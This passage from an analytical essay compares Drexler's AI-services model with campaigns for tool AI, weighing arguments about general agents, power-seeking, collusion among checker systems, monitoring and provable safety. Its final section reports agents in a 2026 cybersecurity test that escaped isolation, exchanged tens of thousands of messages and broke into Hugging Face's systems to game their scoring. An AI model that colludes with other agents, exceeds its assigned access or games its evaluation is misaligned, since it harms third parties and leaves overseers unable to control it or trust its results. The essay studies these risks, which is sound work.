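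Drexler wrote that the "C" in Comprehensive AI Services effectively means the same as the "G" in AGI. He saw generality as the goal of the services, and thought people could have it without putting it all into one agent. Aguirre keeps the idea that a set of systems can be general as a whole, but treats generality in any one system as a risk factor.

Aguirre's definition of generality also combines the range of tasks a system can already do with its ability to learn new ones. Drexler wanted to separate the two. He pointed out that we call a child intelligent for her ability to learn, and an expert for what she can already do. In people, learning and competence usually go together, but AI developers can train a program and then release it as a product that no longer learns. Drexler thought that combining the two hid many of the options for controlling AI. A regulator who followed him would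 ask what a product can do now and, separately, whether it can change.

Drexler and Aguirre also give different explanations of how a collection of systems can be general. Drexler treats general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new abilities, so a set of services becomes general when it includes the service of developing more services. Aguirre emphasizes combining existing systems. One of his examples is ChatGPT, which can write code for the mathematics program Mathematica and then run it. Such a combination can handle many kinds of tasks, but it would be general in Drexler's sense only if it could also produce the tools it lacked.

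### Agents, and who makes the decisions

In the 2019 report, agents are one class of product that AI services can supply. Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and he included developing stable, task-focused agents among the services. He also warned that self-modifying autonomous agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if nobody properly directed or constrained them.

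The tool campaigns keep much of this. Aguirre lists an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic systems because, although it acts on its own, it is neither general nor very capable. Tegmark counts autonomous driving as tool AI. Perhaps most importantly, the campaigners share Drexler's belief that the most dangerous agents are optional.

The Foresight Institute and Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on how much agency or autonomy a system has, while Drexler put more on whether its task has limits. Drexler could accept an agent with a great deal of freedom if its job were small and ended on time, but a scale of autonomy would rank that agent as risky because of its freedom.

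Cohen and colleagues single out long-term planning agents, which brings them closer to Drexler's reasoning, though it is unconfirmed whether they drew on his work. Drexler linked the drive to acquire resources and avoid shutdown to open-ended goals about the indefinite future, and thought that tasks with a limited time horizon need not produce it. But he did not think long-term problems were dangerous in themselves. In his view, a service could help people plan a railway for the next fifty years and finish its work that afternoon. A ban on long-term planning agents would have to distinguish this service from an agent that works for fifty years to get the railway built.

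Drexler and Aguirre disagree about how competition affects human control. Drexler accepted that companies and armies would hand tactical control to machines where fast reactions bring an advantage. He thought they had much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it. Aguirre thinks that competition will lead people to delegate corporate, military and trading strategy too, and that they will find it very hard to take those decisions back.

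This disagreement affects policy at least as much as the one about engineering costs. Drexler's view implies that rivals can use superintelligent advice and stay in charge, while Aguirre's implies that the quality of the advice is itself the danger. Aguirre's evidence is that people already delegate work to AI because it is cheaper, faster or better, or because they are lazy. Most of that work is routine, and he admits that people can still easily take it back, so the evidence does not show whether they would delegate strategy too.

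Drexler's position depends on people being able to judge the advice. Aguirre replies that an adviser far more powerful than its client could argue just as convincingly for a different decision. Drexler partly anticipated this objection, arguing that developers can optimize advice for its expected results without optimizing it to win acceptance. But he allowed that competition might favor systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", and this concession makes his confidence about strategic decisions harder to share.

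### Recursive improvement

The clearest reversal concerns AI that helps build better AI. Drexler expected such AI and based the services model on it. He argued that if AI advances can speed up and gradually automate every human task, they must also be able to do this for the parts of AI research still left to people. In 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods. He thought human insight would remain necessary for some time, but that each automated task would help automate the next, at a pace with "no obvious limits".

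Drexler denied that this required an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, testing models and searching for better algorithms, and no single system needs to be able to do them all. The technology as a whole can improve even if each released product stays fixed. Drexler considered fast automation of basic research safe because it only produces better building blocks, but he thought the applications people build from them need careful management.

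"A Narrow Path" proposes a ban on AI that improves AI, which would stop this process. ControlAI's narrower wording, "autonomous self-improvement", is closer to Drexler's distinction, since he too worried about agents that transform themselves. Its effect would still depend on whether a regulator applied "self" to one program or to a laboratory of programs that improve one another.

Aguirre's position is less absolute. "Close the Gates" listed recursively self-improving systems among those that may be too risky even to develop. It described them as able to become much more capable without humans "in the loop", or in ways their designers did not anticipate. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop. A research system that Drexler considered manageable might therefore fit Aguirre's description of an intrinsically risky one.

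They disagree about whether speed is dangerous when no single agent is in charge. Drexler thought people could manage a fast process by controlling its resources and its products. But he also wrote that automated research could bring both ordinary and extreme AI risks sooner than people expected, so someone who accepts his account of the process could still want to slow it down.

### From a forecast to a legal program

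Drexler offered the services model as both a description and a prescription. He thought developers were already building services and should deliberately continue. He called it fortunate that the safe course matched what the industry already did, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures don't slow their work. The guidelines he had in mind would start by recording existing good practice, which would place little burden on anyone, and were not meant to "impede the momentum of competitive AI development".

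The campaigns alter this advice by seeking to make it law, and reverse it by trying to impede that momentum. They also describe the industry differently. Aguirre wrote that narrow AI "has never been the true goal of the field", and pointed to several leading companies founded specifically to build AGI. Drexler looked mainly at what the industry produced, such as translation and image recognition. Both descriptions were accurate, since a company can sell services for years while working toward AGI.

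Drexler knew that many people wanted to build AGI, so he thought it likely that somebody would do so "unless actively prevented". A campaigner can reasonably quote this as a reason to act. But in the same passage, Drexler looked to superintelligent-level services to provide security that would make the arrival of AGI less threatening.

Turning guidance into law also requires a precise boundary. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Aguirre expressed a related doubt in an earlier version, writing that the word "superintelligence" suggests a bright line that probably does not exist. In 2025 he nevertheless proposed numerical limits on computation to prevent superintelligence from being built. This did not mean he had changed his mind about the technology, since a legal limit can be useful even when danger increases gradually, as it does with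 driving speed.

### Using part of a framework

A campaigner can adopt Drexler's architecture without accepting his economics or his hopes for superintelligence. Similarly, a city can require fireproof doors even if it disbelieves the inventor's claim that they cost no more than ordinary ones. The requirement matters most when the claim is false, because builders would otherwise choose the cheaper door. Aguirre's use of the services model is coherent for the same reason. He names it as an example of a safer design, and in note 127 he does not suggest that Drexler supports his limits.

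This defense works as long as the part of the report that the campaigns kept does not depend on the part they left out. Many of the safety features that Drexler described do not depend on it. Developers can test components separately, release them in fixed versions and have independent systems check one another's work, whether or not this is cheaper than training one large network.

Drexler's promise of comprehensive benefits is harder to separate from the rest of the report. It depends on services that can develop new services, so campaigners who would forbid AI from improving AI could not rely on it. It also depends on services reaching a superintelligent level, so campaigners who would stop AI short of that level need their own evidence that tools can deliver most of what people want. Aguirre offers some, such as AlphaFold, and he promises less than Drexler, since he accepts that some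 benefits would come later.

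## Do general agents offer anything that services do not?

Aguirre kept Drexler's architecture but dropped his claim that developers would lose nothing by choosing it. Drexler wrote in a section heading of his 2019 report that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". The claim matters for policy because it bears on what people would give up if governments banned general agents, and on whether companies would want to build them.

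Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean a single autonomous system that modifies itself, holds every ability internally and pursues goals in the world. His model counts task-focused agents as services, so demand for software that drives trucks doesn't refute him. His claim is therefore narrower than the common one that people will prefer tools to agents, and most arguments against tools don't fully apply to it.

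### The argument from value

Drexler identified two reasons why people think AGI is unavoidable. The first is that AI that improves itself will turn into a general agent anyway, which he answered with his account of automated research. The second is that a general agent would be so useful that nobody could resist building one.

He replied to this second reason that customers value an AI system because it does a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and none of these jobs needs every ability that AI could have. Customers will also want new things that require new abilities, but a service can develop those too. Armies and companies could therefore get what they want without a general agent. Scientific curiosity and the old dream of a humanlike machine would still lead some people to build one, though he thought these motives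 weaker than military and economic competition.

Drexler added that a general agent would be harder to build, since one system must do the work of a full set of services. It looks simple only because the difficult parts are hidden inside it. Its builders must also give it goals that motivate all the useful tasks and no others, whereas the builders of a translation service only have to make it translate well. He expected services to develop step by step through ordinary engineering, while AGI would need a conceptual breakthrough.

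Drexler applied the argument to medical research. Safety researchers had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that cancer research consists of many tasks. Some people develop techniques or model biological systems, others compare proposals and allocate money, physicians treat patients, and regulators oversee much of the work. Different AI systems could take on different parts. Human oversight would remain because the law generally requires it, and AI could improve that oversight by describing how each research plan would affect people. He saw no clear technical advantage in giving the whole job to one agent.

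This argument is persuasive about what the work requires, but part of its conclusion is true by definition. Drexler defined comprehensive services to cover anything a general agent could do, including coordinating other services behind one seamless interface. In his view, anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unworkable. That is fair, but it means the two designs can differ only in things like price, speed and reliability, and on those he offered engineering arguments, not measurements.

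A single system can keep information that separate services may fail to pass on. Suppose one service designs a clinical trial and another writes the application to the regulator. The first may have rejected a higher dose because of a detail in an old study, and unless it passes that detail on, the second cannot explain the choice. A single system that did both jobs would still have the reason. Engineers could make the first service pass on more, but if they keep doing so, the two services will share nearly all their information and will barely be separate.

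Boundaries between systems also benefit the buyer. Engineers already ask for competing proposals, send designs to independent reviewers and have one team attack another's work. Drexler pointed out that these practices need separate parties and would still work at superintelligent levels. A hospital that cannot judge a treatment plan has good reason to pay for a second system to criticize it, but a person who wants a holiday booked probably does not. The balance between general agents and separate services may therefore differ between markets, which is a weaker conclusion than "no compelling value" but a more believable one.

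### What competition would reward

A general agent might still be worth having if it won contests that services lost. Drexler conceded fast tactical decisions to machines, but not strategic ones. He argued that an AI system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a leader.

He did not think choosing would slow anyone down much. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, yet that strategy includes an almost immediate counterstrike. A leader short of time could glance at a menu of good options and make "a quick, gut choice", or approve in advance a strategy that leaves room for extraordinary circumstances. He thought leaders would rarely need a completely new strategy faster than any person can think, especially if they had received superb advice beforehand. Handing over control would therefore bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He expected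 senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forcibly removed them.

Drexler also doubted that one agent could become far more capable than the rest of the world. Many groups develop AI with many different tools, so he thought the total capacity outside any one system would exceed the capacity inside it. He therefore found it unrealistic to imagine, as safety researchers often had, a powerful AI confined in a box with only humans outside. Because an AI design is software, whoever has it can also train and run it many times for different purposes, including checking other copies. An agent would be surrounded by systems about as capable as itself, which makes it less attractive to anyone who wants to dominate.

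The weak point is the assumption that capability will stay spread out. In the next section of the same report, Drexler acknowledged that rapidly improving private tools might open a wide gap between a leading developer and everyone else. He thought, probably rightly, that the leader could still organize its work as services. But with such a gap, others would be less able to protect themselves against an agent the leader chose to build, and the leader would have more to gain by building it.

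The image of AI that nobody can box also poses a problem for prohibition. If many groups can build highly capable systems, many can also build a dangerous one. Drexler classed this as a risk from bad actors, reasoning that only reckless or malicious people will choose the unsafe way of working when the safe way has few drawbacks.

### Gwern's case for agents

An influential argument on the other side predates Drexler's report. In 2016 the independent essayist Gwern Branwen, who usually publishes as Gwern, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually. He was arguing against a proposal that the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky had discussed in 2011. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver into taking it. On this account, a tool works out which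 action is best and reports it, while an agent works this out and then takes the action.

The economic half of Gwern's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's part of the work takes a fixed share of the total time, then improving everything else can never speed up the whole by more than

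greatest possible speedup = 1 / (the person's share of the time)

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double the program's speed. A rival who removes the supervisor does not face this limit. As the software improves, the supervisor accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the advantage of removing her grows. Replacing her with a program that is worse in many respects may even be profitable, as long as it is cheaper or faster.

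Gwern added that waiting for a human decision does not always improve the result. In "advanced chess", where players may consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also argued that people want results more than advice. A driver asks for directions to get somewhere, and would rather get there without driving. Gwern conceded that laws and the fear of rare disasters may hold agents back, but wrote that "the pressure will always be there".

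The second half of the argument is more original. A tool might seem to lose only the ability to act, and to think as well as an agent does. Gwern argued that it would think worse, because learning and reasoning involve choices of their own. He followed these choices outward from the inside of a neural network:

- While answering a question, the network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
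- During training, a system can choose which examples to study next and how much to change in response to each.
- Before training, a system can choose the design of the network.
- Once it can act on the outside world, a system can run experiments and see what happens.

The gains can be large. In a simple learning problem he cites, a program given random examples needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, while a program that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of one in a thousand takes 1,000 random examples or about 10 chosen ones. His most vivid case is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman after it played against itself and discovered positions that no human record contained.

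Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so it matches the tool when acting doesn't help and outperforms it when acting does. He says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for it to benefit from its experiments. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

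### How far Drexler can answer

Drexler did not cite Gwern's essay in his 2019 report, but the report contains answers to much of it. Gwern lists the report among his links and summarizes it as a claim that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency. His summary leaves out the agents that Drexler included among his services and the wide range of tasks he wanted the services to cover together.

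The choices on Gwern's list do not have to belong to one system. One program can select the training examples, another can design the network, and the product can be a third program that does neither. Drexler insisted on this separation between a development process and what it produces. AlphaGo fits his account rather well. Its developers trained it by letting it act freely inside a game, and the resulting program only plays Go. Gwern showed that action improves learning, but this does not establish that customers will want the finished product to choose its own goals.

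The proof can also be reversed to favor services. A full set of services includes the service of building agents, so it can always match an agent by supplying one. Like Gwern's version, this shows that one approach can do whatever the other can, but not which is the better choice. Both proofs leave out the resources each approach requires, which is what the two men disagree about.

Amdahl's law is harder for Drexler to answer. He accepted the argument for tactical decisions but relied on strategy being slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's directors take one week to choose a plan that takes fifty weeks to carry out. Replacing the directors would save less than 2 percent of the time, and hardly anyone would take the risk. But if AI shortens the rest of the work to one week, the directors account for half of the total. The faster services carry out plans, the larger the share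 of time taken by human decisions, so the services' success would gradually weaken Drexler's argument. His reply that leaders could choose quickly from a menu helps, but a leader who chooses by instinct contributes very little.

Supervision is also expensive, apart from the delay it causes. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), a blog post partly about Drexler, compares AI systems with corporations. Its author invests in many companies and tends to reward those that maximize the discounted value of their future profits, without trying hard to predict what they will spend on research. That goal is open-ended and has no fixed budget, so it violates the limits Drexler wants for a safe service. Investors accept it because closer supervision would be expensive. The post concludes that the same expense will tempt people to give superhuman systems more agency, and that the comparison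 "weakly suggests" they will postpone the riskier steps until the systems are superhuman.

The comparison is useful because it shows people choosing open-ended goals over bounded tasks when real money is involved. Its limit is that investors can supervise a corporation loosely partly because its people fear prison and sometimes refuse orders, and because courts can dissolve it. Without these protections, investors might supervise much more closely.

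Together, these arguments considerably weaken the case for tools in Karnofsky's strict sense, which only report and never act. They weaken the campaigns' case less, because Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tools and Aguirre allows some narrow agents. Against Drexler, they show only that people will constantly push to loosen the limits on a service's task when a looser task would be easier for them to supervise.

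### What language models changed

Drexler conceded part of his case in his 2023 review of the report. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but now a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument about complexity most, because if one system can have so many abilities, combining them is less difficult than he had supposed. He accepted that language models had undercut the argument significantly, though not decisively. He still thought that services had reduced the value of AGI agents, but he considered it likely that people would develop such agents.

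Drexler's medical example is also weaker now. In 2019 he found it difficult to envision developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system to learn. A general language model comes closer to this than he expected, because its developers train it on text from every field at once and it learns some medicine in the process. Running experiments and treating patients still involve much that no text contains, and he is still right that the work divides into many roles, though one model can fill several of them.

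Drexler did not give up the services model, because a general model need not be a general agent. Developers adapt language models to particular jobs by further training or by instructions, and the adapted versions can be cheaper and more reliable. He took this to mean that general ability makes specialization easier. He also noticed that language models had learned an enormous amount about the world from fixed collections of text, with little or no practice at acting in it, which counts against Gwern's argument. In 2016 people could reasonably have expected that broad intelligence would have to come from agents exploring an environment.

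Gwern drew a different lesson from the same models. He had thought the risk of a tool containing dangerous planning of its own was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text. Drexler gave a similar warning in 2023, saying that language models could readily play the part of an agent with alarming plans. The general model behind a dozen harmless services may need only a software wrapper to become such an agent.

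Also in 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett reassessed the services model more favorably than many readers had. He credited Drexler with several predictions that were far from obvious, including that the world would contain millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. A critic replied that this was only trivially true, because the millions of running copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and mostly the same values, so there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered. The critic also thought that companies sold language models as services for business reasons and that the trend was toward agents.

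Barnett answered that the copies do differ somewhat, because instructions can change a model's values, and that specialization might still divide the work among different versions. He pointed out that human labor is divided into specialties even though a human assistant can have very general abilities. This is a good defense of Drexler's economics but a weaker one of his safety argument, which relies on independent systems to check one another. Two specialists derived from the same model may share blind spots, even if one is trained in law and the other in chemistry.

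The critic was right about the direction of the industry. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, supplements a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The supplement says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems act as agents because this makes business sense and users want it. It also says that wanting docile tools is not enough to get them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If so, general agents could arrive even if no customer wanted one. This brings back the first of the two reasons Drexler thought he had dealt with, but through ordinary training on harder and harder problems rather than self-improvement.

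### Reading the evidence from the market

Commercial evidence is ambiguous because companies sell agents as services. A customer rents an agent, gives it a job and pays for the result, and both Drexler and Gwern can cite the sale in support of their view. Drexler will say that the customer bought a bounded task, while Gwern will say that the customer paid extra so that nobody would have to approve each step.

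| Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold predicts protein structures with a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation | Services, where the task has a clear measure of success |
| Developers adapt and shrink general models for particular jobs | Services, though somebody must first train the general model |
| One language model does the work of many specialized programs | Generality in a single system, which need not be an agent |
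| AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself | Agency during training, with a narrow product at the end |
| Human partners became a handicap in advanced chess | Less human involvement, in a specialized system |
| Laboratories build agents because users want them | Both, unless one knows how open-ended the users' tasks are |

For the same reason, a count of the companies that use agents can't settle the question. A thousand firms might each have an agent that handles refund requests, with a spending limit and a list of permitted actions, and Drexler would call each agent a service. The count would be evidence against his view if the firms gave agents standing authority over broad goals, such as the growth of a whole division, and outperformed competitors that assigned one job at a time.

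Measurements of how long a task an AI model can complete are ambiguous in a similar way. Evaluators usually express the length as the time a skilled person would need. A model that can finish a day's work without help saves a day of somebody's supervision, which is the saving that Gwern predicted. But a task that lasts a day or a month still has an end, and it can have firm limits on its resources and scope. Growth in task length also does not show that people could safely leave a capable model alone, because completion rates do not measure what the model does with that freedom.

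Comparisons between specialized and general models bear more directly on Drexler's complexity argument. A hospital has a reason to keep buying separate services if a specialized medical model reads scans better than a general one, but it may buy one product for everything if the general model is better. Neither result is much evidence about agents, because the general model may only answer questions, and an agent can use the specialized model anyway. Access to specialized models matters particularly in science, where a general system that can call on AlphaFold does not have to be good at predicting protein structures itself.

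A fair test would give two groups of users the same model. One group would give it an open-ended goal and let it choose its own tasks, while the other would give it a series of bounded tasks toward the same goal. If the second group got equally good results using about the same money and attention overall, that would support Drexler's position for that line of work. Much better results from the first group would count against it.

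### A premise that pulls policy two ways

Drexler's premise that services are as good as general agents and easier to build appeals to anyone who wants to ban general agents, because it implies that people would lose little under a ban. But if the premise is true, companies have little reason to build general agents even without a ban, so there is little need for one. If it is false, companies will build general agents for profit. A ban may then be necessary, but people would be giving up something valuable, and campaigners could no longer cite the 2019 report to argue otherwise.

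The conflict is strongest if one assumes that companies know their interests and bear all the consequences of their actions. It helps to separate the extra value a general agent has for its builder from the harm it is likely to do to others.

| Extra value to the builder | What a well-informed company does | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | Builds services | Costs little, and stops only the mistaken or reckless |
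| Some, but less than the harm to others | Builds the agent | Gives up the value and prevents a larger loss |
| More than the harm to others | Builds the agent | Costs more than it saves |

Companies may be mistaken, either because of the inertia that Drexler complained of or because they habitually imagine AI as a person. Markets usually correct this kind of error on their own, as investors stop funding products that lose to cheaper ones. If a general agent escaped control, there might not be time for that correction. But this argument for intervention requires regulators to understand the technology better than the companies that build it, and a government that is often wrong about AI would be a poor judge of which projects are foolish.

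The gap between private gain and social value makes a stronger case, because it doesn't require anyone to be making a mistake. A trading firm that removes its human supervisor may act a few thousandths of a second before its rivals and take money they would have made, but the world gains very little. The same is true of an army that automates its command to stay ahead of another army doing the same. Gwern's evidence comes largely from contests like these, in which being slightly faster or better than an opponent is worth a great deal. Drexler asked what services people need. Both can be right, because an agent may win the contest without producing anything a service couldn't have supplied.

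Rivals in this position could all gain from a rule that binds every one of them, much as athletes gain from a ban on doping. This gives the campaigners a coherent argument and explains why they want an international agreement. But the argument requires them to say that general agents give their owners a real advantage, which is more than Drexler conceded. It also covers only some uses. If an agent could discover a drug sooner than any set of services, it would be producing something new, and a ban would make patients wait longer for the drug.

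The remaining possibility is that most developers behave sensibly and a few do not. *Book Review* describes Drexler as assuming that somebody will eventually build a general agent, "if only for the lulz". A small chance for each developer adds up. If each of n developers independently has probability q of building one, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If fifty developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of building a general agent, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a product with no compelling value could still be more likely than not to appear. Drexler's premise is compatible with a ban, since responsible companies would lose nothing from a law against something they did not want to build.

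Such a law has to work on the people least inclined to obey it, so it depends on enforcement. As long as a general agent needs an enormous cluster of chips, there are few places to inspect. But if advanced services lower the barriers to building one, as Drexler expected, a ban would be easiest to enforce early on, when few people are tempted to break it. The corporate comparison also suggests that the temptation would be strongest after the systems are already superhuman.

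Someone who expects the ban to fail might prefer the opposite policy. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools. It argues that this probably would not work, because people will make agents anyway, "because ML researchers love making things". The first agent could then use every improvement already made in the tools' ability to plan. The essay suggests it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on the tools, so that agents arrive while the available planning tools are still weak.

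On this view, an agent could use the same services that Drexler thought would give defenders a head start. Speeding up agents to reduce this danger would be reckless, because it would also bring the danger sooner. But the objection does apply to a ban that lasts a few years and then collapses. If people spent those years improving the tools and neglected the defenses, the first agent built afterward would have more capable tools than if there had been no ban.

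## Does dividing AI into bounded tasks keep it under control?

People who prefer AI services to general agents assume that a service will keep to its task, whether they expect the market or the law to bring such services about. In 2019, Drexler gave two main reasons to expect this: a system with a limited job has little to gain from power, and different systems can catch one another's misbehavior. The campaigners assume something similar when they call tools manageable, though Aguirre adds "probably, in principle".

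### Why a limited job gives little reason to seek power

Drexler was answering two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal.

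Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has limited reach. If great intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small one, and a system with a small goal has no reason to seek vast power or resources. His translation service, for example, would not need a larger goal if it became more intelligent. He thought people could limit the scope and duration of essentially all practical tasks, including building, monitoring and upgrading other services.

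He also reported an awkward counterexample from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A program with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's answer is that developers should also charge a system, in the objective they give it, for the resources it uses and for side effects that matter to people. Suppose that completing a task is worth V to the system, that some drastic step would raise its chance of success by Δp, and that the objective charges c for that step. The step is worth taking only if

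Δp × V > c

A bounded task fixes the value of success, so a developer can set the penalty for side effects high enough that drastic steps aren't worthwhile. Without a penalty, even a tiny improvement justifies a drastic step, however small the task. Control therefore depends mostly on the penalty, which is hard to design because somebody has to anticipate which effects people would mind. Drexler proposed training separate models to predict human approval for this purpose. A deadline helps less, since a system can do a great deal of damage before the deadline.

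Drexler expected optimization to remove abilities that a service does not need, much as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. An efficient translation program, for example, would never plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would use computation and contribute nothing to the translation. He wrote that optimized components would have no spare time for thinking about world domination.

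Language models weaken this argument considerably. The same model can translate text and plan routes, and developers often give it a bounded task by writing an instruction, which leaves all its other abilities in place. Distilling the model into a small, specialized one comes closer to what Drexler had in mind.

Drexler also proposed controls that do not depend on a system lacking abilities. One is to monitor which services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production should use services that prepare and deliver food, and a request to a service that makes nerve poisons should set off an alarm. This still works with a language model if someone monitors its requests.

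### Why a crowd of systems might not conspire

If limits on tasks fail and each system might give deceptive answers to pursue its own aim, one could still ask several superintelligent systems to check each other. Many safety researchers expected such systems to collude, but Drexler replied that engineers can easily arrange conditions in which collusion breaks down. Collusion is difficult when many participants have to join and one defector can ruin the plan. It is also difficult when the participants have different histories and objectives, make one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot see, and know little about their common situation.

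Drexler thought ordinary good practice, such as comparing proposals and assigning critics to find faults in them, would produce these conditions anyway. Each system receives only the information its problem requires. Engineers can also use fixed versions that remember nothing from one problem to the next, so one system cannot return another's help later. He concluded that adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer.

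How much safer depends on how different the components are. Imagine ten critics, each with an even chance of going along with a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is about one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some shared cause, such as common training, makes them all decide alike. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.051

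which is about fifty times higher, and an eleventh critic would barely reduce it. These numbers are invented, but they show why Drexler called diversity essential, and why it matters that many of today's specialized services descend from a few general models.

Drexler also considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and arrive at the same plan without communicating. He answered that such systems would also work out that some of the others, serving as judges and competitors, were unlike them, and would see that a joint deception was likely to fail. This is a good answer if the judges really are different. The analysis also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives.

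### The risks Drexler admitted

Drexler wrote that the safety features of services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI. Services can help people build dangerous agents and can help criminals, as he repeated in 2023. Some services would also do harm by performing their assigned tasks well. He mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot rewarded in training for forming supportive emotional relationships with people and prolonging conversations. He expected AI systems to have "enormous scope" to please the people they harm.

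An owner can also choose an open-ended goal. Drexler imagined someone giving a learning system full internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. He noted that having the means to control AI does not prevent accidents or abuse.

Drexler was less certain about what services might do as a group. The world economy already tends to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its technology, though no single mind directs it. He expected a system of services to have similar tendencies but did not think these tendencies amounted to a will. He warned, however, that linked services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behavior. He asked for research on how to avoid such behavior but did not settle how people would recognize it in time.

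Drexler offered his controls as a catalog for developers to choose from as they gained experience, and did not claim that any of them would be enough. That is a reasonable way to start a research program, but a regulator who has to approve a particular system needs stronger assurance that its controls are enough.

### A number and a reason to believe it

The guarantee Aguirre wants is meant to be firmer. It would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other dangerous industries already estimate the average time between failures and publish their evidence.

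Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate, but slowly. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million runs, they would need about three million runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to take place under conditions like those in which people will use the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, acknowledges this difficulty, stating that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

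Mathematical proof could give a better reason to expect an AI system to stay under control. Aguirre's example is a proof that a person can always shut a program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI systems that write proofs will extend this to the software around models and even to the models themselves. He calls the plan "very ambitious". His liability scheme requires less, since a developer can also qualify with a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

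*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, sets out this program. Aguirre cites Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture alongside the services model. The paper argues that AI systems may soon be as important to safety as critical infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide the evidence of safety themselves.

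A guarantee of this kind has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct. For software that runs a dam, the world model would cover rainfall, the water level and the gates, and the specification would set a maximum water level. The proof would show that the software always opens the gates in time to stay below that level, even in the worst storm the model allows.

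The main objection is that most of the physical world is much harder to describe than a dam. Nobody has a mathematical account of the human body, let alone of a society, that is accurate enough to prove that a system will never harm anyone. A proof can be flawless and still rest on a bad description:

P(harm) ≤ P(world model wrong in a way that matters) + P(harm, if the model is right)

The proof might reduce the last term to one in a billion, but the developer still can't guarantee a risk much below 1 percent if there is a 1 percent chance that the world model omits something important.

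Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. It can contain ranges instead of exact values, and a cautious specification can forbid any action whose effects the model cannot predict. Operators can also compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. This reply is convincing for dams, chips and software, but much less so for a system that gives political advice, because its answers could have almost any consequence. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm instead of proving a limit, which covers more situations but gives less assurance.

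*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible and keep the guaranteed systems competitive. This is still a hope about future research. But the approach gives bounded tasks a second use, because a developer has to describe less of the world when a system does less in it. Safety would then come from the proof and not depend on whether the system had a motive to misbehave.

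### When agents left their assignments

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, reconstructed the agents' behavior in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each agent's bounded task was to break into one piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

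Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. This resembles Minsky's chess example, in which a narrow goal leads to a very large subgoal. The scoring, as METR describes it, did not penalize agents for trespassing on another company's systems, so c in the inequality was roughly zero.

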